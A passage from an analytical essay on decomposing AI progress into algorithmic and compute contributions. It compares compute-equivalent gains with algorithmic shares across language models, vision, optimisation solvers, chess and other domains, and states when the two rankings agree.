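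A more basic difficulty is that very different gains in compute can look almost the same in loss. On the fitted curves from the scaling runs, the transformer's advantage in loss stays between 0.56 and 0.64 from 10¹⁶ to 10²² FLOP, while its compute-equivalent gain rises from 15 to 3,200. Model 7's typical prediction error is about 0.22, several times larger than the variation in that advantage. A regression could therefore describe the transformer almost equally well by treating it as a constant improvement in loss.

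The choice of equation can then determine the estimated gain. Ho and colleagues modeled the transformer as reducing loss by the same percentage at every scale, so their estimate of its gain rose by only about 9% between 10²² and 10²⁵ FLOP. With the exponents from the scaling runs, the same thousandfold increase in compute would raise the gain about fifteenfold.

Mertens and colleagues ran a more direct test on their 809 models. They let the effect of compute differ between release periods by adding terms that multiply the period by the logarithm of compute. In the earliest period, a tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds by 0.64. The estimated effect was 0.13 larger in the middle period (standard error 0.17) and 0.16 larger in the latest (standard error 0.19), but neither difference was statistically significant.

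The estimates are too imprecise to rule out an important change in the slope. The estimated slope rose from 0.64 to 0.80, but the 95% interval for the change runs from about −0.22 to 0.54. The point estimate is a 25% increase, the same proportion as the rise from 0.08 to 0.10 in the worked example. If it were correct, the gain from newer methods would be about six times larger for a model at the 95th percentile of compute than for one at the 5th.

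The test also cannot confirm or refute the results for LSTMs and Chinchilla scaling, because all 809 models came out after October 2022. By then, developers had long since adopted transformers, and Hoffmann and colleagues had published the Chinchilla recommendation.

Among major developers' models, the slope is 1.10 for those with less compute and 0.47 for those with more, which also suggests that a single slope does not fit the data well. The two groups are split by compute rather than release date, so the difference does not show that newer methods have a flatter scaling law. The relationship may flatten at high compute, or errors in the estimated compute of the largest models may make it look flatter. If it does flatten, and newer models tend to use more compute, the test for changes over time would be biased towards a lower slope in later periods. A real increase could then be larger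 than the estimates suggest.

Published results seldom include old methods run with a lot of compute or new methods run with very little, so deliberate scaling experiments are a better way to find interactions between algorithms and compute.

### When compute limits the value of better algorithms

An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026) examines what scale dependence would mean for forecasts. Economists usually start with a simple production function:

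capability = A × T

Like the Solow residual, the quality of the algorithms A is whatever remains after dividing capability by training compute T. The appendix contrasts this with the extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once A reaches T:

capability = min(A, T) × T

An analyst who applied the first equation in a world that followed the second could badly misread the history. Suppose algorithms are always good enough for the available compute, so capability is T². Dividing by T leaves T, so algorithms appear to improve exactly as fast as compute. If compute grows steadily, a regression on time would show steady algorithmic progress. But this apparent progress would stop when compute stopped growing, even if researchers kept inventing better algorithms.

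The distinction matters for whether AI that automates AI research could cause rapid progress without more compute. To estimate this, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* assumes that a 1% improvement in algorithms raises capability as much as a 1% increase in compute. Under the alternative equation, once A exceeds T, a 1% increase in compute raises capability by 2%, and a 1% improvement in algorithms adds nothing. Existing scaling laws would then reveal the effect of compute but not of algorithms.

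The appendix treats Gundlach and colleagues' results as conclusive evidence against the first equation. Their own wording is weaker, and a few small scaling runs are not enough to rule the equation out. The second equation is meant as an extreme case, and nobody has fitted it to data.

The same appendix offers another explanation for the results, which economists call directed technical change. Developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. They had little reason to look for methods suited to small amounts of compute, and they could not have tested methods that need far more compute than they had. If compute stopped growing, researchers might turn to methods for smaller training runs, as some academic laboratories already do, so rapid progress would still be possible.

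If this is right, "new algorithms with the old compute" can mean the algorithms developers actually invented, run with little compute. The scaling runs measure this case, and a Shapley calculation needs it. The phrase can also mean the algorithms developers would have invented if compute had never grown. Those might have worked much better at small scale, but no experiment with existing algorithms can measure how much better.

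## Whether the methods rank domains in the same order

Researchers use these measures to compare domains, for example to ask whether algorithms have mattered more in image classification or in language modelling. Ranking domains by algorithmic share can give a different order from ranking them by compute-equivalent gain, because the share also depends on how fast compute grew.

### The algebra of the two rankings

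Let g_A be the yearly growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and g_C the yearly growth rate of compute, both continuously compounded. If better methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale, the algorithmic share of the growth in effective compute is

g_A/(g_A + g_C) = 1/(1 + g_C/g_A)

Compute equivalents therefore rank domains by g_A, while shares rank them by the ratio g_A/g_C. The domain with the larger g_A has the smaller share whenever its g_C is larger by an even greater factor. For example, suppose that each year algorithms improve 3-fold and compute grows 4.5-fold in one domain, while algorithms improve 2-fold and compute grows 1.5-fold in another. The first domain's g_A is 1.6 times the second's, but its g_C is 3.7 times as large, so its algorithmic share is 42%, compared with 63% in the second.

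Real algorithms can produce the same reversal. Ho and colleagues describe a comparison by Thorsten Koch and colleagues of optimisation software from about 2001 and 2020. Linear programming finds the best values for a set of quantities under linear constraints, and mixed-integer programming also requires some of the values to be whole numbers. Computers became about 20 times faster over the period. Better algorithms added a further 9-fold speed-up for linear programs and a 50-fold speed-up for mixed-integer ones. Spreading these gains over 19 years allows a comparison with language models, for which Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress doubles effective compute every 8.4 months and that physical compute doubles every six:

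| | Algorithmic gain per year | Growth in computing power per year | Algorithmic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | 1.12-fold | 1.17-fold | 42% |
| Mixed-integer programming | 1.23-fold | 1.17-fold | 57% |
| Language modelling | 2.7-fold | 4-fold | 42% |

Language models rank far above mixed-integer programming by compute equivalents but below it by share. Linear programming has the same share as language modelling, although its algorithms improved much more slowly.

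The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the 20-fold figure covers only the speed of a computer, while the growth in compute for language models also includes spending on more chips. Counting extra spending on optimisation would lower the solvers' shares. But the speed-ups also leave out problems that the older solvers could not finish. In one recent benchmark, 62% of problems went from taking more than 24 hours to an average of 104 seconds.

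Domains with similar algorithmic shares can therefore have different rates of algorithmic progress. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a 2013 survey by Katja Grace of six domains, including factoring and physics simulation, which found that gains from algorithms were 50–100% as large as gains from hardware. That corresponds to algorithmic shares of 33–50%, but the domains' rates of algorithmic progress could differ widely if their hardware use grew at different speeds.

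### Image classification and language modelling

Vision and language can be compared most directly because the same regression approach gives both a rate and Shapley shares for each. Their rates are nearly equal. The doubling time is 8.95 months in vision and 8.4 in language, and the intervals overlap widely. Even the order of the central estimates is uncertain, since the main coefficients alone reverse it, giving 8.1 months for vision and 8.7 for language.

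The shares look much less alike. Algorithms receive 25–70% of the gains in vision and 5–40% in language, and the median across the published pairs of models is 35% in vision and 17% in language. The difference remains when the pairs cover similar years:

| Approximate period | Vision pair | Algorithmic share | Language pair | Algorithmic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 to 2016 | AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 65% | RNN to LSTM | 41% |
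| 2012 to 2020 | AlexNet to ViT-H/14 | 44% | RNN to GPT-3 | 19% |
| 2016 to 2019 | ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 25% | LSTM to GPT-2 | 13% |

The grouping of the factors cannot explain this gap. Ho and colleagues split algorithms into two factors, which should raise the algorithmic share for language, because splitting them tends to raise their combined share when returns diminish.

Grouping data with compute affects how large the gap between vision and language appears in summaries. Erdil and Besiroglu's 30–55% for compute in vision excludes data, but the 60–95% reported for language includes it. Epoch AI describes the language figure as the share of "increased compute and training data". Adding compute and data in vision gives 29–75%.

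The metric is also an unlikely explanation in vision, because switching from accuracy to log-odds changes the algorithmic share by at most 1.4 percentage points in any of the eleven pairs. Ho and colleagues published shares only for perplexity, so a similar check is not available for language.

A better test is to compare algorithms' share of the growth in effective compute in each domain. Neither group published this share for its pairs of models, but the existing results allow an approximation. In the vision equation, better methods and more compute both raise u, and the Shapley calculation divides the credit between them roughly in proportion to how much each adds. From AlexNet to ViT-e, more efficient use of compute accounts for 36.0% of the gain and more compute for 43.6%. Algorithms therefore supplied about 36.0/(36.0 + 43.6), or 45%, of the growth in effective compute. Across all eleven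 pairs, algorithms' share ranges from 29% to 69%, with a median of 40%.

For language, the long-run trends give algorithms a share of 42%, so the difference between the domains nearly disappears. The remaining difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in the rates. With compute growth held fixed, the intervals for the doubling times imply shares of 21–65% for the vision pair and 30–57% for language. Epoch AI says algorithms have contributed roughly half as much as compute to language modelling, which would be a share of 33% rather than 42%.

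The results differ for individual pairs of language models. Between the 2012 RNN and GPT-3, efficiency gains accounted for about 4% of the growth in effective parameters and 34% of the growth in effective data. Effective compute is proportional to the product of the two, so the algorithmic share of its growth must lie between 4% and 34%. The same calculation gives an upper limit below 42% for nine of the twelve language model pairs. These limits are approximate and probably too high, because a Shapley calculation with diminishing returns tends to overstate the smaller factor's share, and efficiency is the smaller factor in these pairs.

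Algorithms' shares in language are therefore low mostly because compute grew so much between the chosen models. At the estimated rate of algorithmic progress, a share of at most 34% means compute grew at least sixfold a year between the RNN and GPT-3. The 45% share for AlexNet to ViT-e implies that compute grew only about 3.5-fold a year over ten years. Many early language models learned only from a benchmark's own small training set, which made the later growth in data and compute especially large.

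Vision and language thus have nearly equal rates but different shares, as the algebra predicts when compute grows at different speeds. The rates are too uncertain to show which domain is ahead, so this is not a clear example of the ranking reversing. Newer estimates for language would not settle the order either. The direct comparisons in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* range from a 2-fold to a 400-fold saving per year and cover later models than the vision study, and Ho and colleagues consider them quite unreliable.

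### Two benchmarks with mostly the same models

Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis of MMLU-Pro with MATH Level 5, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. Of the two, MATH shows the larger gain from shared progress and the smaller role for compute:

| | MMLU-Pro | MATH Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 809 | 785 |
| Compute-equivalent gain from shared progress | 7.5-fold | 11-fold |
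| Compute's share of the best early model's score | 77% | 75% |
| Compute's share of the best late model's score | 88% | 73% |
| Efficiency gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles of models | 41-fold | 186-fold |

Algorithms mattered more for MATH by both measures. This is expected, because the two benchmarks share most of their models, so compute grew by a similar amount for each. When g_C is equal, the benchmark with the larger g_A must also have the larger algorithmic share.

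However, the difference in shared progress can explain only a small part of the difference in compute's share. Suppose the compute of the best models grew 5,000-fold for both benchmarks, as it did for MMLU-Pro. A 7.5-fold gain from shared progress would be 19% of the growth in effective compute from compute and shared progress combined, and an 11-fold gain would be 22%. The published shares of compute differ by 15 points because they also depend on the effects of individual developers and models. They are also shares of a score, not of an improvement, so they depend on an arbitrary starting point. Mertens and colleagues did not publish a breakdown of the improvement on MATH, as they did for MMLU-Pro.

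The order of the two rates is also uncertain. If the errors in the MMLU-Pro coefficients are treated as independent, the rough 95% interval is 2-fold to 25-fold, and the estimate for MATH is well within it. Most models also saw four worked examples before answering the MATH questions, but the eleven that Mertens and colleagues added from Epoch AI, mostly proprietary or very large models, saw none, which could have lowered the scores of some of the best models.

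### Chess, Go, weather, proteins and oil

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compared five domains by regressing performance on the logarithm of computing power:

- **Chess and Go:** performance is the program's Elo rating, a scale on which the difference between two players predicts their results against each other. Ten times as much computing power is associated with a rise of 242 points in chess and 246 in Go.
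- **Weather prediction:** performance is the error in US temperature forecasts. Ten times as much computing power is associated with an error about a third of a degree Fahrenheit smaller.
- **Protein folding:** performance is the similarity between the predicted and actual structures, from 0 to 100. Ten times as much computing power is associated with a rise of 6.7 points.
- **Oil exploration:** performance is the proportion of BP's exploratory offshore wells that found oil. Ten times as much computing power is associated with a rise of 43 percentage points.

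Thompson and colleagues summarise the importance of computing power by R², the fraction of the variance in performance that it explains. For chess, they attribute the remaining 12% to other causes, such as better algorithms. As a check, they also regressed changes in performance on changes in computing power, so that two series which merely rise together would not appear related:

| Domain | Observations in the main regression | R², levels | R², changes |
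|---|---|---|---|
| Weather, three days ahead | 22 | 94% | 37% |
| Chess | 31 | 88% | 3% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 87% | 95% |
| Oil exploration | 33 | 85% | 18% |
| Weather, seven days ahead | 18 | 73% | 3% |
| Go | 104 | 49% | 24% |

Computing power explains much more of the variance in chess than in Go when both are measured in levels, but less when they are measured in changes. Thompson and colleagues point out that the test in changes is demanding, because it requires designers to benefit from new hardware immediately. Even so, it shows how much of the high R² values in levels could come from trends shared by computing power and performance.

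The unexplained variance doesn't measure algorithmic progress in either column. The regressions for chess, Go, weather and proteins have no time trend, so if computing power and algorithms both improved at perfectly steady rates, computing power would explain 100% of the variance, no matter how much algorithms contributed. Thompson and colleagues partly acknowledge this by noting that their figures for computing power also cover the new algorithms that designers needed to use it.

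Comparing chess and Go shows that R² is a poor measure of what caused a gain. Chess programs improved by 37.6 Elo points a year, and multiplying the regression's slope by the growth in computing power gives 34 of those points, or 90%. For Go, the same calculation gives 71 of 84 points, or 85%, although the performance data go back further than the computing data. These shares are similar, but R² is 88% for chess and 49% for Go, mainly because Go programs are more scattered around the trend. Both shares probably overstate the role of computing power, since the slopes also include the benefit of better algorithms.

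In oil exploration, Thompson and colleagues removed the time trend before calculating R², because drilling becomes harder as companies use up the easier sites. With computing power held constant, BP's success rate fell by 14 percentage points a year. An analyst who used this trend to measure algorithmic progress would conclude that exploration software was getting worse. Removing the trend avoids that mistake but also removes any steady improvement in algorithms, so the remaining 15% of the variance cannot measure that improvement.

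Thompson and colleagues base their causal argument on experiments by engineers in each field, not just on the regressions. For example, forecasters test whether a bigger computer would help by letting a one-hour calculation run for two hours. Such tests can show that more computing power improves performance, but not what fraction of the historical gain it caused.

A protein-folding experiment suggests that the difference can be large. Researchers at Rosetta@home, a volunteer computing project, ran the same software with increasing amounts of computing power. Computing power explained 77–97% of the variance, which Thompson and colleagues do not find surprising because nothing else changed. But in their table, ten times as much computing power raised the score by only 0.3 to 0.8 points out of 100, compared with 6.7 points in the historical regression. Their text gives increases of 3–8%, which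 does not match the table. If the table is correct, better methods may account for most of the historical slope. That slope is based on only five systems, including both versions of AlphaFold. The comparison is only suggestive, because the historical figures use a different measure of computing power.

Chess is the only one of the five domains for which these studies also cite evidence resembling a compute equivalent. Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis by Hippke, which found that a modern chess program running on an ordinary 1994 computer would have played at Garry Kasparov's level. IBM's Deep Blue needed 480 specialised processors to beat him a few years later. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a 2022 study by Tom Adamczewski that compared chess programs at a fixed processor speed and found that hardware was roughly twice as important as software.

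Adamczewski's result implies that algorithms account for about a third of progress, nearly three times the 12% of variance that the regression leaves unexplained. If that share held while computing power for chess grew by 38% a year, algorithmic progress had the same effect as increasing computing power by about a further 17% a year. The true figure could be higher, because Thompson and colleagues measure computing power in positions searched per second, which also rises when programmers write faster code.

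### The time people need to complete a task

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), the economist Ali Merali applied a similar decomposition to the work people do with AI. Merali randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to work with one of 13 language models or without AI. The participants completed tasks such as revising a report or analysing an experiment, usually in about 26 minutes.

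Merali regressed the logarithm of the time taken on the model's release date. The logarithm fell by 0.083 a year, which means the time fell by about 8%. In a separate regression on compute, the logarithm fell by 0.061 for each tenfold increase. Compute grew about sixfold a year, so it accounted for 0.048 of the yearly fall, and Merali attributed the remaining 0.035 to algorithms. The abstract gives algorithms' share as 44%, but the discussion gives 42%, which matches these figures. Dividing 0.035 by 0.061 also gives a compute-equivalent gain of 10^0.58, or about 3.8-fold a year, which Merali does not report.

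Separate regressions on compute and release date are a weaker method than a single regression on both. The compute regression does not control for release date, so its slope may include some of the benefit of better algorithms. It also includes only people with AI, while the release-date regression adds people who worked without AI and treats them as if they had used a model from November 2022. Part of the release-date trend may therefore be the benefit of having any AI at all.

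The compute coefficient is also very imprecise, with a p-value of about 0.31. With the total yearly fall held fixed, the coefficient's 95% interval corresponds to an algorithmic share anywhere from −68% to 153%. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how these professions rank among domains.

Merali's results for two kinds of task show the same instability. Agentic tasks required several steps with other tools, such as spreadsheets, while non-agentic tasks involved only analysis and writing. Applying Merali's subtraction to each kind gives these results:

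| Tasks and control variables | Algorithmic gain per year | Algorithmic share |
|---|---|---|
| Non-agentic, basic controls | 19-fold | 62% |
| Agentic, basic controls | 0.9-fold | −8% |
| Non-agentic, full controls | about 40 billion-fold | 93% |
| Agentic, full controls | 4-fold | 43% |

Both measures rank non-agentic tasks above agentic ones, with either set of controls. They have to agree because the calculation uses the same growth in compute for both kinds of task. The 40 billion-fold compute-equivalent gain is clearly not a real saving. It is that large because its formula divides by the estimated effect of compute, which is almost zero. A share does not become so extreme, so it can make a poor estimate look more reasonable than it is.

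The split also depends on which outcome is measured. When people used AI for non-agentic tasks, models with more compute did not lead to better work, although the models' own answers improved by about half a grade on a seven-point scale for each tenfold increase in compute. Merali suggests that people made some of the best models' answers worse by editing them. The same subtraction would attribute slightly more than 100% of the improvement in the quality of people's work to algorithms, compared with 62% of the saving in time. Part of that difference could again come from including people without AI in only one of the regressions.

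Translation is another possible domain. In an earlier experiment published under the same main title, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) gave 300 professional translators a total of 1,800 tasks. A tenfold increase in compute made them 12.3% faster, about twice the effect in the later experiment. This measures how much people gain from compute, so ranking translation by algorithmic progress would require a similar estimate for algorithms.

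### When the rankings must agree

None of these studies ranks several domains by both measures. The table brings their results together, and an asterisk marks a figure that the original study did not publish but that follows from its results:

| Domain | Method | Algorithmic gain | Algorithmic share | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | Regression and Shapley values | 2.5-fold a year | 25–71% of the gain in accuracy; 45% of effective compute from AlexNet to ViT-e* | 2012–2022 |
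| Language modelling | Regression and Shapley values | 2.7-fold a year | 5–41% of the fall in perplexity; 42% of effective compute* | 2012–2023 |
| MMLU-Pro | Regression on compute, period and developer | 7.5-fold in total | 28% of the gain in log-odds* | 2022–2025 |
| MATH Level 5 | Regression on compute, period and developer | 11-fold in total | Not estimated | 2022–2025 |
| Linear programming | Old and new solvers | 1.12-fold a year* | 42%* | 2001–2020 |
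| Mixed-integer programming | Old and new solvers | 1.23-fold a year* | 57%* | 2001–2020 |
| SAT solving | Old and new solvers on old and new computers | Not estimated | 55% of the gain in problems solved* | About 2000–2019 |
| Chess | Programs at a fixed processor speed | 1.17-fold a year* | About 33%* | Growth in compute from 1957–2019 |
| Go, weather, proteins and oil | Regression on compute alone | Not estimated | Not estimated | Varies, 1956–2021 |
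| Consulting, data analysis and management | Separate regressions on date and compute | 3.8-fold a year* | 42–44% | Models since 2022 |

The shares in the table measure different things, so sorting that column would not produce a meaningful ranking. The rankings by rate and share must agree when four conditions hold:

1. The shares are shares of the growth in effective compute, not of a gain in accuracy, perplexity or another score.
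2. The rate and the share cover the same years and count the same improvements as algorithmic, for example by treating better data the same way in every domain.
3. Better methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale.
4. Compute grows at the same rate in every domain.

The fourth condition is stricter than necessary. Two domains will still rank in the same order if compute grows no faster in the one with faster algorithmic progress, or grows faster by a smaller proportion than algorithmic progress does. The measures agree for MMLU-Pro and MATH, for the two kinds of optimisation problem, and for Merali's two kinds of task because compute grows at the same rate within each pair.

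The third condition is the hardest to check, and it fails for the change from the LSTM to the transformer in the scaling runs of Gundlach and colleagues. If two domains both made this change and differed only in how fast their compute grew, 4.1-fold a year in one and 1.5-fold in the other, the transformer's compute-equivalent gain would grow by 59% a year in the first and 14% in the second. These figures use the exponents from those runs for the LSTM and the "Retro" transformer. A ranking by compute equivalents would then put the first domain well ahead, even though the algorithmic share of the growth in effective compute would be 25% in both.
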